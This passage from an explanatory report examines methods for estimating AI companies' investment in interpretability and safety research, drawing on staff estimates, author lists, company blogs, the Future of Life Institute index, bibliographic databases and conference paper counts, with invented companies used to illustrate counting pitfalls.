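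Large differences between estimates in the same row of the table probably come mostly from who was counted, not from changes in staffing. Anthropic's safety staff, for example, did not triple between September 2025 and March 2026. McAleese counted technical researchers on dedicated teams, while Glass.ai counted almost anyone whose work made AI safer, and that difference could easily account for most of the gap.

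Z.ai gave two figures in answer to the same question, but they may not cover the same teams. In December 2025 it reported 20 to 30 people across three teams, one of which handled post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In July 2026 it reported "10+" people in a single Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. The apparent cut of at least half may mean that Z.ai reduced its safety staff, or that it stopped counting the post-training team. The size of any cut is also unclear because "10+" has no upper limit.

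McAleese's article has a graph of growth since 2010, but it can't show whether any one company grew, because his model assumes that each organisation has had its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. In the model, Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010 and OpenAI has 15 in 2016. McAleese agreed with a reader that this made the early totals too high. His 2022 version instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew by the same number each year.

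The choice of rule greatly affects the 2022 baseline. Anthropic, which started in 2021, already had 40 technical safety researchers in 2022 under the constant rule, but about 11 under the older rule. The corresponding estimates are 30 and about 24 for Google DeepMind, and 15 and about 10 for OpenAI. Neither rule uses any evidence about how many people those companies employed in 2022. The constant rule also assumes that no surviving team shrank, and whether any did is one of the things an observer wants to find out.

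Applying the same definition and method at two dates would work for measuring change. If Glass.ai repeated its search in March 2027 with the same rules, it would repeat some of its earlier omissions and false inclusions, and much of that error would cancel out when comparing the two years. The estimated change could then be fairly accurate even if both totals were wrong.

### Counting the people who sign papers

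Author lists are one source an outsider can use to estimate team size with the same method across several past years. The method is to collect the interpretability papers that meet a fixed definition, keep the authors who list the company as their affiliation, merge different spellings of the same name, and count each person once per year.

An invented company, Cedar, publishes three interpretability papers in 2024, with 22 names on them in total. Counting each person once and leaving out those who work at universities gives 14 Cedar authors. In 2025 it publishes four papers, and the same method gives 20. Cedar's author count rises by 43 percent even though its team has shrunk.

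| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar authors on interpretability papers | 14 | 20 |
| Guests from other teams | −3 | −7 |
| Authors who left before the end of the year | −1 | −4 |
| Honorary authors | −1 | −2 |
| Engineers on the team who signed nothing | +2 | +2 |
| Researchers with nothing published yet | +1 | +1 |
| **People on the team at the end of the year** | **12** | **10** |

Most of the increase comes from guests, people from other parts of Cedar who ran an experiment or trained a model for one paper and then went back to their own work. If each of the seven guests in 2025 contributed a month of work, together they added about 0.6 FTE, but they are counted as seven researchers in the author count.

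The four people who left before their papers came out are especially hard to account for, because a shrinking team can have more such leavers than a growing one. Honorary authors, such as a manager who approved the project but did none of the research, inflate the count in most years. The count can also miss engineers who work full time on the software everybody else depends on but never appear on a paper.

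A stricter count, limited to people named on at least two of the company's interpretability papers within two years, would drop most guest authors. It would also drop researchers who spent those two years on one large project, and keep a manager who is named on every paper. It makes sense to report both counts and to check a sample of the names against staff profiles to see who has left.

OpenAI's papers on sparse circuits and on chain-of-thought monitoring have 17 authors between them, more than the 15 people McAleese estimated for OpenAI's entire technical safety staff a few months earlier. Either several of the 17 came from outside that staff or his estimate was too low, and probably both are true. The sparse-circuits paper lists six authors, which is a reasonable first guess at how many people OpenAI had on that project, but not at how many full-time equivalents (FTE).

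### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Public promises about computing power are much rarer than statements about staff. Interpretability was only one of the team's approaches, so the pledge gives little indication of how much computing power would have gone to studying models' internals.

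The pledge also covered a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of OpenAI's total shrank as the company acquired more. If the total had grown tenfold, the promised 20 percent would have become 2 percent. And a promise to provide computing power isn't evidence that the researchers received it.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded it. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that two key members of the team left complaining that OpenAI put financial gain ahead of reducing the dangers.

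By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, one of its founders, and Jeffrey Wu, who later moved to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, said the resignations had decimated the company's researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

With Sutskever and Leike, that makes ten people, a heavy loss compared with the 15 that McAleese estimated for OpenAI a year later. But this counts only departures, a weakness Lempel saw in his own notes, and OpenAI may have hired replacements. It was still doing interpretability research in late 2025, when the sparse-circuits paper came out, and it listed mechanistic interpretability in both of the later surveys. The departures are good evidence that OpenAI's interpretability work suffered a setback in 2024, but we can't tell from them whether it had recovered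 by 2026.

Figures on how a company divides its computing power would be much better evidence than a pledge. Anthropic introduced a measure of this kind in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much AI research its models do and how well people oversee them. Such a measure would have to list interpretability separately from other research to show how much a company invests in it.

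### Fellows, grants and start-ups

Companies also pay for interpretability research by people who aren't on the team. Fellows are the easiest to count. They are usually early-career researchers who join a company or an outside training programme for a few months and work under an experienced supervisor. A company that takes on ten full-time fellows for six months each has added five FTE for the year, but a list of names would show ten extra people.

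If an outside programme pays the fellow, the company invests only the supervisor's time, perhaps a few hours a week, even if the resulting paper carries the company's name. Members of Google DeepMind's team co-wrote or supervised several of the papers counted among its outputs in the previous section, so some authors may never have been on its payroll. Glass.ai counted fellows as safety staff, which is reasonable for measuring how many people do the work, but less so for measuring how much the company spends.

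Grants to outside researchers are investment too, though it's often unclear what they pay for. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, OpenAI pointed to the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, with at least $1 billion to be spent in the year from March 2026. OpenAI listed independent testing and foundational safety research among the purposes. Even a small part of the money could exceed the cost of a typical interpretability team, but OpenAI's answer gives no figure for interpretability. It would be wrong to add the money to OpenAI's total on the assumption that some of it must go to interpretability.

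Stakes in start-ups also complicate the headcount. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company for which McAleese estimated 29 staff. Adding all 29 to Anthropic's total would overstate its investment, since Goodfire has other investors and its own customers. One could allocate staff by ownership, so that an investor with a 5 percent stake would count about 1.5 of the 29. A simpler approach is to leave start-up staff out of the headcount and record the stake separately as money, in the year the company paid it.

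### Interpretability's share of the company

A team's share of the company is its size divided by the company's total staff, and both numbers are uncertain. A fair range runs from the lowest plausible team size divided by the highest plausible total to the highest plausible team size divided by the lowest plausible total. The two figures should also refer to roughly the same date, because AI companies have grown so fast that using a total from a year later can make a team's share look much smaller than it was.

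OpenAI's total staff is at least roughly known. It had about 770 employees in November 2023. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company planned to nearly double its workforce, to 8,000 by the end of the year, which implies slightly more than 4,000 employees at the time. Intelligibberish is a small site reporting the news second-hand, so 4,000 to 4,500 is a sensible range.

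McAleese's count of 15 safety researchers can serve as the low figure. The high figure is 30, double that count, to allow for the large undercount that the reader suspected. The table uses these figures for OpenAI and uses Glass.ai's broader count for the other rows.

| | Safety staff | Total staff | Safety staff as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 15–30 | 4,000–4,500 | 0.3–0.8% |
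| OpenAI, end of 2026, if safety staff stayed the same | 15–30 | 8,000 (planned) | 0.2–0.4% |
| Four companies together, March 2026 | 373 | Over 11,000 | About 3.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 119 | Not given separately | Above 3.4% if total staff were below about 3,500 |

The rows for OpenAI are not comparable with the others because they count only researchers on technical safety teams, while Glass.ai also counted people in product safety and security. This makes OpenAI's share look much lower. Interpretability would be a fraction of either share. The sparse-circuits paper has six authors, and if all of them had worked on it full time, they would have been about 0.15 percent of OpenAI's staff.

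The change over time is more informative than any of these percentages. OpenAI's workforce grew more than fivefold between November 2023 and March 2026. To keep its share, an interpretability team with five researchers in late 2023 would have needed about 26 by March 2026, and roughly 52 by the end of the year if OpenAI reached its target. That seems unlikely after the departures of 2024, so interpretability's share of OpenAI's staff has probably fallen since late 2023, even if the team itself is now larger. This conclusion is more secure than any estimate of the team's size because it doesn't depend on knowing the exact number.

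Dividing Anthropic's 40 by its 119 doesn't show that a third of its safety staff work on interpretability. The 40 covers all of Anthropic's technical safety research, regardless of its category label, and the 119 comes from another source six months later. A proper estimate would need one source that counted both groups at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's question would have produced that if Anthropic had filled in the numbers.

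For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to decide what to count as the company. Most employees of Google, DeepMind's parent company, have no role in building AI models, and many of Meta's tens of thousands of employees work on social networks and advertising. Dividing by the parent company's staff would make any interpretability team look negligible. The staff of the AI division is a better denominator, but reorganisations can change it suddenly. McAleese's entry for Meta covers a safety group that he dates to 2025, so it can't be compared with anything in 2022. Measuring a trend for Meta would require choosing a fixed set of research groups, including those that predate the reorganisation, and counting the same kinds of staff each year.

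## Counting papers from company websites and preprints

Publications are the easiest way to extend an estimate back to 2022, because they carry dates and mostly stay online. Outsiders can look up what Anthropic published in 2023, for example, even though they can't reconstruct its staff list from that year. Three published counts compare the safety research of several AI developers. They differ on which companies increased their safety research over time, and only one reports interpretability separately.

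### Safety papers from 2022 to mid-2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. It covers technical work that could make AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The count was meant to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

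They went through the posts on the companies' websites by hand and followed links to research. They also searched arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, using a program that kept papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author who listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. They then read titles and abstracts, dropped irrelevant papers, and assigned each remaining paper to the best fit among 11 categories. They used a language model to check these choices and changed some of them as a result.

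The first version of the study had only 61 papers because of a coding error. The corrected version, from 25 September 2024, has 80.

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 61 | 80 |
| Papers on mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 |
| Interpretability's share | 28% | 24% |

The correction raised the total number of papers by almost a third but added only two on interpretability, so interpretability's share fell by four percentage points even though nothing at the companies had changed.

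The corrected text still lists 12 of 17 interpretability papers as Anthropic's, a count left over from the first version, although the total is now 19. In the first version, Anthropic had 71 percent of the interpretability papers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had five between them. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic now has 12 to 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74 percent, which is still the largest share.

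Delaney and colleagues suspect that this lead may reflect Anthropic's own values and history more than incentives shared by all AI companies. They also point out that mechanistic interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas a paper on defending models against attack can help attackers. Interpretability therefore probably makes up a larger share of these companies' published safety research than of all their safety research.

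The published totals can't show a trend because they pool 31 months of papers. Sorting the papers by year would help, but Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, and counted the combined company after that. Google DeepMind's count could therefore rise in 2023 just because it covered more researchers.

### What the search missed at Google DeepMind

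A commenter writing as a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the study's list had missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He was commenting on *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a forum post that introduced the study. He named three missing papers, two blog posts that he considered as substantial as some of the Anthropic posts on the list, and two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition of interpretability.

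One of the study's researchers replied that neither search had found the missing papers. The papers' titles didn't contain the right keywords, and the company's website didn't link to them. A keyword search can easily miss interpretability papers, since a title about sparse autoencoders may not mention safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues also searched an academic database for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). This finds more papers but still misses some.

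The researchers decided not to add the missing papers, because correcting the list for only one company would have made it inconsistent across companies. This was sensible, since adding papers whenever an employee complains would favour companies whose employees read forums.

The blog posts are harder to classify. The study included Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, short collections of results that the interpretability team posts most months, because Anthropic's website labelled them as papers. But in the June 2026 edition, which includes work by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and says that some will probably never become papers. The study left out Google DeepMind's two blog posts because the company's website did not label them as papers.

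The next table keeps Anthropic's 12 papers from the first version and adds the items the commenter named.

| Interpretability items counted | Total | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the study | 17 | 71% |
| With Google DeepMind's three missing papers | 20 | 60% |
| With its two blog posts as well | 22 | 55% |
| With two more papers under a broad definition | 24 | 50% |

Anthropic still has half of the items in the last row, but it no longer has more than the other two companies combined. The last row isn't a better estimate than the first, because nobody searched in a similar way for missing work at Anthropic or OpenAI, and the commenter had a natural interest in his own team's record. Still, adding seven items is enough to change the description of the field from "mostly Anthropic" to "half Anthropic".

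### Yearly totals in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes a yearly count of technical safety research in its July 2026 index. Zach Stein-Perlman began the list for AI Lab Watch, his project for evaluating AI companies, and covered work up to July 2025. The institute's staff then extended it to 31 May 2026 and added five companies.

The list includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misuse or from models that pursue the wrong goals. Examples are mechanistic interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to check. Code, data and model weights can also qualify, though companies nearly always release these with a paper. The list excludes system cards, research on making models more capable, and papers on hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact.

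| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 31 May) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts all technical safety research and doesn't separate out interpretability. Anthropic's 20 items in 2025 could include a dozen on interpretability or only two or three. The institute links to the underlying list of 127 entries. If two people sorted the entries under the narrow and middle definitions, they would have a yearly interpretability count for every company, which would be far more useful here than the totals.

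As a measure of safety research in general, the table shows Anthropic's output nearly tripling between 2023 and 2025 while Google DeepMind's fell by about a third. The 2026 figures cover only five months. If each company kept the same pace all year, Anthropic would release about 19 items, Google DeepMind 17, OpenAI 12 and Meta 7, and Google DeepMind's decline would have reversed. But researchers often release papers around conference deadlines, so five months is a poor guide to a full year.

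OpenAI's count rose from 2 items to 12 in 2024, the year of the Superalignment resignations. Some of those papers may have been nearly finished when their authors left, as at the invented company Birch. The drop to 9 in 2025 fits that explanation but is too small to confirm it. In any case, it would be a mistake to read the 2024 figure as a sign that OpenAI was investing more.

In *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, Zach Stein-Perlman admits that his choices about what to include were somewhat inconsistent, and he warned at the time that the spreadsheet was "currently unreliable". He mostly ignored papers that a company wrote with outside researchers, a policy he called "pretty bad". He left the project partway through 2025, and the institute's staff may have used different criteria. A small change in the number of papers between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from the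 change of compiler.

The list isn't independent of the study by Delaney and colleagues either. Stein-Perlman started from their spreadsheet and was pickier about which papers counted. If both sources missed the same Google DeepMind papers, their agreement about the company would be very weak evidence.

He had hoped to ask safety researchers to score each paper for quality, but gave up because he expected to struggle to find scorers. A short technical note therefore counts as much as the result of a year's work. He also thought smaller companies should get more credit for the same number of papers, but that company size was too hard to measure. A rough adjustment is to divide the 2025 totals by McAleese's September 2025 estimates of technical safety staff, which gives 0.6 items per researcher at OpenAI, 0.5 at Anthropic, 0.3 at Google DeepMind and 0.2 at Meta. This moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic,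 but the staff estimates are so uncertain that the order of those two could easily be wrong.

### Safety's share of published research

Lennart Finke instead estimated what share of each company's published research is about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, dating back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, dating back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He had one of Google's Gemini models use the titles to estimate the probability that each piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

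The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The result for Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. For two of the three companies, his trend is the opposite of the one in the Future of Life Institute's count.

| | Number of safety items, 2023 to 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Safety's share of published research (Finke) |
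|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rose from 7 to 20 | Fell |
| OpenAI | Rose from 2 to 9 | Rose |
| Google DeepMind | Fell from 13 to 9 | Rose slightly |

Both results for Anthropic could be correct, because the company now publishes on many other subjects. Its research pages list 231 posts across seven teams, including 28 on economics, 30 on engineering and 20 on science. Interpretability accounts for 35, or 15 percent. In July 2026, the ten latest publications on its main research page, *Research*, included work on flying a drone, controlling robots and how Canadians use Claude, and only one was by the interpretability team. Finke considered this explanation, allowing that the people who work on capabilities might simply have become more vocal.

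The same problem is worse for Google DeepMind. One reader told Finke that it publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the safety share of its papers but doesn't show how it divides its effort on language models. The same reader doubted that any public data could answer the question, since companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

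Titles also give too little information to classify interpretability research reliably. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't mention safety in its title, and a classifier given only the title could reasonably file it under "other". Reading the abstracts would fix most such cases.

The more serious objection came from another reader, who pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site that Finke's program hadn't searched. The reader supplied 15 examples, compiled by Claude, and Finke agreed that he would need to make a second version.

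These omissions would push Anthropic's trend downwards, because Finke's program missed little at the start of the period and a great deal at the end. None of the 15 examples is dated earlier than November 2024 in the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, and at least 12 are from 2025. The whole blog has 11 entries for 2024 and 37 for 2025, although a few are job or fellowship announcements and some also appear on the main site.

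The effect can be large, as an invented company called Dogwood illustrates. In 2024 it publishes 20 pieces of research on its main site, 12 of them (60 percent) about safety. In 2025 it publishes 40 pieces there, 16 of them about safety, and opens a second site with 30 more safety papers. Its safety share falls to 40 percent on the main site but rises to 66 percent across both. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic's true trend was flat, rising or still falling without repeating Finke's work on both sites.

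### Where companies post their research

A search of preprints alone can miss some of the best-known interpretability papers of the period, because Anthropic's interpretability team has published them as web pages on its own site since 2021. The site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explains that the team considers interactive articles especially useful for this research. The team would once have sent them to *Distill*, an online journal that published such articles, but *Distill* had gone on hiatus.

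Even for Anthropic's interpretability team alone, a journalist could truthfully report three different counts, depending on the page and which posts are included. The team's section of the main Anthropic site has 35 posts. A feed of Anthropic's separate site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, has 49 from January 2022 to 6 July 2026, or 28 without the monthly updates and links to work on the alignment site.

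Combining sites can lead to double counting. *Activation Oracles*, which describes a method for training a model to answer questions about its own internal activity, appeared on the alignment site in December 2025, and the interpretability team's site also listed it. Finke's program missed it, but a program that searched both sites without comparing titles would count it twice.

At about the same time, in December 2025, OpenAI opened a research blog for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. A member of the alignment team explained in the launch post, *Announcing*, that a lot of the company's safety research had not had a place to be published because it was too short or informal for the main blog. In *Hello World*, the first post on the new site, OpenAI promised work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published" and warned that the posts wouldn't be full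 papers.

A count of posts will therefore probably show OpenAI's safety output rising in 2026, even if its researchers do the same work as in 2025. Counting only full papers would avoid most of this increase, but it would also miss much of the Google DeepMind team's work, since the team announced its negative results on sparse autoencoders and its change of direction in forum posts.

The best remedy is to count pieces of research instead of web pages. Each piece counts once, in the year it first appeared, wherever the company published it. It helps to start with the names of people known to work on interpretability at the company and look up everything they released, because searching by name is more reliable than searching by keyword or website. This takes longer than scraping a blog, but any one company has few enough interpretability researchers to make it practical.

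### Anthropic's interpretability output in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's papers are the easiest to count because its interpretability team keeps a dated index. The count below includes only items that report a new method or finding, so it excludes essays, announcements and monthly updates. Work that appears on both of Anthropic's specialist sites counts once, and two papers released on the same day count as two. The narrow count covers attempts to take a model's internals apart, and the middle count adds work that uses those internals in other ways. The classifications are based on the one-line summaries in Anthropic's indexes, so someone who read every paper in full might reclassify one or two items.

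| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to early July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts on the interpretability site | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 6 |
| Without monthly updates and links to the alignment site | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| **Narrow definition** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **9** | **3** |
| **Middle definition, both sites** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **14** | **5** |

The narrow count for 2025 includes *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced a way to follow the steps a model takes to respond to a single prompt, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also includes smaller studies, such as one on how a model keeps count and one on how computation-tracing tools can give misleading results. A paper on whether models can report their own internal states is only in the middle count, because it isn't aimed at breaking the model's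 computation into parts.

For 2026, the narrow count includes a tool for studying attention heads (the components that move information between words), a paper on a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal state into text, are a borderline case. They belong in the middle count because they explain that state without dividing it into features.

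Anthropic's output clearly rose between 2024 and 2025, but the size of the increase depends on the counting rule. The total number of posts rose by 46 percent, while the narrow count more than doubled. Anthropic described three of the four items in the 2024 narrow count as preliminary notes. Excluding notes and progress reports would leave one item in 2024 and seven in 2025.

The increase was also uneven over the year. Four of the nine items in 2025 appeared between 25 July and 7 August. If the team had waited until January to publish them, the narrow counts for 2025 and 2026 would have been five and seven, and the same research would have looked like growth in 2026. With numbers this small, a one-year change needs a test for chance before it is treated as a trend.

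The 2026 figures cover only part of the year, so it is fairer to compare them with figures up to the same date in earlier years. By 6 July, the narrow count was two in 2022, two in 2023, one in 2024, four in 2025 and three in 2026. The site had six posts of all kinds by that date in both 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's published interpretability work therefore held roughly steady in the first half of 2026, after a large increase the year before.

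None of the posts on the alignment site that Finke missed appears to qualify for the narrow count, but the site matters a good deal for the middle count. Four of the 14 items in 2025 were alignment research that used a model's internals: *Activation Oracles*, a study of cheaper ways to monitor models, a method for confining dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so it can be removed, and automated auditing agents with access to interpretability tools. An observer who checked only the interpretability team's site and ignored its links would have missed all four. The middle count grew faster than the narrow one in 2025, which suggests applied work on internals was spreading beyond the interpretability team.

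The publications are moderate evidence that Anthropic's investment in interpretability increased up to 2025, and they show no sign of a cut since then. It would be surprising for a team to double its output while shrinking, and the rise appears under every rule in the table. However, the counts don't show that Anthropic hired more interpretability researchers. The team might have published more in 2025 because its new tracing tools made follow-up studies quick, or because work begun in 2024 was ready.

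### Other companies under the narrow definition

OpenAI and Google DeepMind spread their interpretability work over general research pages, preprints and forum posts, so the narrow definition gives only minimum counts for them. OpenAI has at least one item for 2025, the paper on sparse circuits by Gao and colleagues. Google DeepMind has at least two, both tests of whether sparse autoencoders are useful. The one by Kantamneni and colleagues may count as only part of a paper for the company, depending on how one handles shared authorship.

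Meta's nine entries in the Future of Life Institute's table could include interpretability research, but we can't tell how much from the total. Meta published one qualifying safety item in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. These numbers are too small to make the increase striking, and it may have nothing to do with interpretability.

Anthropic's nine items for 2025 come from a complete index that includes short studies, while OpenAI's one and Google DeepMind's two come from a handful of publications prominent enough for outsiders to notice. These counts therefore don't show that Anthropic did three times as much as the other two combined. Delaney and colleagues' list had much the same imbalance, and seven additions were enough to close the gap.

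## Correcting paper counts for database gaps, shared authorship and chance

Outsiders who want to compare thousands of papers usually start from a bibliographic database. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers, is a common choice, but it misses a much larger share of some companies' work than of others'. These uneven gaps distort a comparison more than missing a tenth of every company's papers would, because equal gaps cancel out. Coverage has to be corrected first, since the other corrections can't add missing papers.

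### Papers the database doesn't have

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The database OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers, so they added papers scraped from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. They didn't do the same for Meta, and they say their sample probably understates corporate research as a result.

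The repair made the comparison uneven in another way. Anything on Anthropic's or OpenAI's research pages could enter the sample, including blog posts, but a Google DeepMind paper had to be in OpenAlex and use a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. This excluded the forum posts in which the company's interpretability team reported some of its main results.

Meta's total looks far too low. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues credit Meta with 64 generative AI papers, the same as OpenAI and two more than Anthropic, while Google DeepMind has 969. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) used the same database, OpenAlex, and found 3,329 AI papers by Meta between 2010 and mid-2023. Its longer period and coverage of all AI research make a higher count likely, but a fiftyfold difference is hard to explain that way. One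 possible cause is that OpenAlex splits large companies into several entities, such as "Meta (Israel)", which Cottier and colleagues merged. A search that used only one entity would miss papers listed under the others.

Even when OpenAlex includes a paper, it may not link it to the company. Cottier and colleagues found 236 works whose authors had written "OpenAI" in their affiliation, but the database labelled only 81 works as OpenAI's. For DeepMind, the figures were 1,182 and 801. The GPT-3 paper had no OpenAI label, but a 2017 reprint of an older image-recognition paper had one because one of its authors had since joined OpenAI.

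Cottier and colleagues corrected OpenAI's record by hand, adding 82 works and doubling its total to 163. This raised the average number of OpenAI authors per year from 16 to 31, so a headcount estimate based on the uncorrected author lists would have missed about half the authors.

The gaps also vary over time, which matters more when measuring a trend. When Cottier and colleagues did their analysis in 2023, OpenAlex had less data for 2022 and somewhat less for 2021, because one of its main sources had stopped adding new entries in May 2021. If OpenAlex never filled that gap, a count starting in 2022 would begin too low, and better coverage in later years would look like growth.

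Databases also list some papers twice. Fourteen percent of the works that Cottier and colleagues first retrieved had the same title as another entry, usually because both a preprint and a published version appeared. Matching titles removes most duplicates but misses papers that researchers renamed between versions.

### How Strauss and colleagues treat interpretability

Strauss and colleagues sort safety papers into eight topics, including "Interpretability and Transparency". This topic covers methods for explaining model behaviour, clarifying decisions and making AI less of a black box, so it is close to the broad definition used here and would include explainable AI. Because each paper gets only one topic, a study that uses a model's internals to detect deception could easily be classified under alignment, and a white-box audit under testing and evaluation. The category is too wide for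 the narrow definition, and it probably misses a good part of the work that fits the middle one.

Strauss and colleagues don't state an interpretability total for any company in their text, and their chart of each company's papers by topic omits counts below ten. For the five companies combined, interpretability appears to rank fourth of the eight topics by number of published papers, behind testing and evaluation, alignment, and privacy and security. This ranking is little help in judging whether any one company's interpretability work grew.

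The company totals should be recoverable, since the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the study, points readers to the study's replication code and supplementary materials. Somebody would still have to reclassify the papers, and the data end in March 2025. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* in 2026, but it covers the same papers and period.

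The "All Generative AI" row in the study's tables seems to leave out the safety papers, because the total reaches 9,439 only when the safety row is added to it. Companies therefore have 383 safety papers out of 2,540, or 15 percent. Dividing 383 by the 2,157 papers in the "All Generative AI" row would overstate the share as 18 percent.

### Dividing a paper among its authors' institutions

Fractional authorship credits each institution with the share of a paper's authors that belong to it. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets 0.5 of a paper. Strauss and colleagues use this method, giving every author equal weight and assigning each to a single institution. Fractional counting reduces the companies' 383 safety papers to 255. If authors contribute equally, outside co-authors did about a third of the work on those 383 papers.

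Cottier and colleagues instead gave every company on a paper full credit. This made little difference to their rankings, because only 3.6 percent of the papers they counted involved more than one of the companies they studied. Giving full credit makes a larger difference when the co-authors come from universities or training programmes, as they often do in interpretability.

Suppose an invented company, Elm, moves from doing its own research to supervising other people's.

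| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written entirely at Elm | 4 | 2 |
| Papers with one Elm author out of five | 0 | 6 |
| **Count with full credit** | **4** | **8** |
| **Fractional count** | **4** | **3.2** |
| **Papers that Elm led** | **4** | **2** |

Elm's output doubles, falls by a fifth or halves, depending on the rule. The fractional count is the best single estimate of investment because it comes closest to counting Elm's own people. It can still be very inaccurate for any one paper, since a supervisor who spent an hour a week on the project gets the same fifth of the credit as the student who ran all the experiments. The full-credit count is also worth reporting, because a widening gap between the two suggests that a company is doing more of its research through outsiders.

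Dividing credit by affiliation can noticeably lower a small total, such as Google DeepMind's two papers in the narrow count for 2025. Kantamneni and four co-authors wrote one of them. If only two of the five were at Google DeepMind, the company gets 0.4 for that paper, and its minimum count for the year falls from 2 to 1.4.

A 2026 count of papers at three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, shows how far the rules can diverge for a real company. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety research. The compilers then searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations and decided which organisation had led each paper.

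Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107. The compilers didn't count a company as the leader if it had a single author among university researchers, and they could credit a fellowship programme that a paper mentioned only in its acknowledgements. They also say they were lenient in naming non-corporate leaders, so 42 may be a little low.

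### Why conference counts penalise Anthropic

Interpretability is the largest of the 17 safety topics in the conference count, with 657 papers, or 28 percent of the total. In 2023 it overtook research on adversarial robustness, which protects models against deliberately misleading inputs. The compilers put explainable AI in a separate class outside safety, so their interpretability category is narrower than the one Strauss and colleagues use. The headline results don't break down each company's papers by topic, so the company figures below are for all safety research.

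| | Safety papers at the three conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety items on the Future of Life Institute's list, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 74 | 28 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |

Anthropic is last of the three in one column and first in the other, partly because it didn't exist in 2019 and 2020. The larger reason is probably that its interpretability team publishes its main work on its own website instead of submitting it to conferences, so conference counts omit that work.

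A company can also change where it publishes. If OpenAI's researchers started posting on the company's new alignment blog instead of writing for conferences, its conference count would fall even if its staff and budget stayed the same. Reviewing also takes months, and these conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so even a steady team's count will vary from year to year by luck.

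The advantage of conference counts is that every paper has passed roughly the same test, so a company can't raise its total by putting short notes on a website. For a company that has always published mainly through conferences, the trend in accepted papers may well be more reliable than the trend in its web posts.

A company's share of the field's conference papers is a poor measure of the company, because the share can fall while its output grows. The number of safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, mostly because of researchers outside the organisations that the compilers tracked. A company could have tripled its conference output since 2022 and still have lost most of its share. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a tracked organisation or a known funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve.

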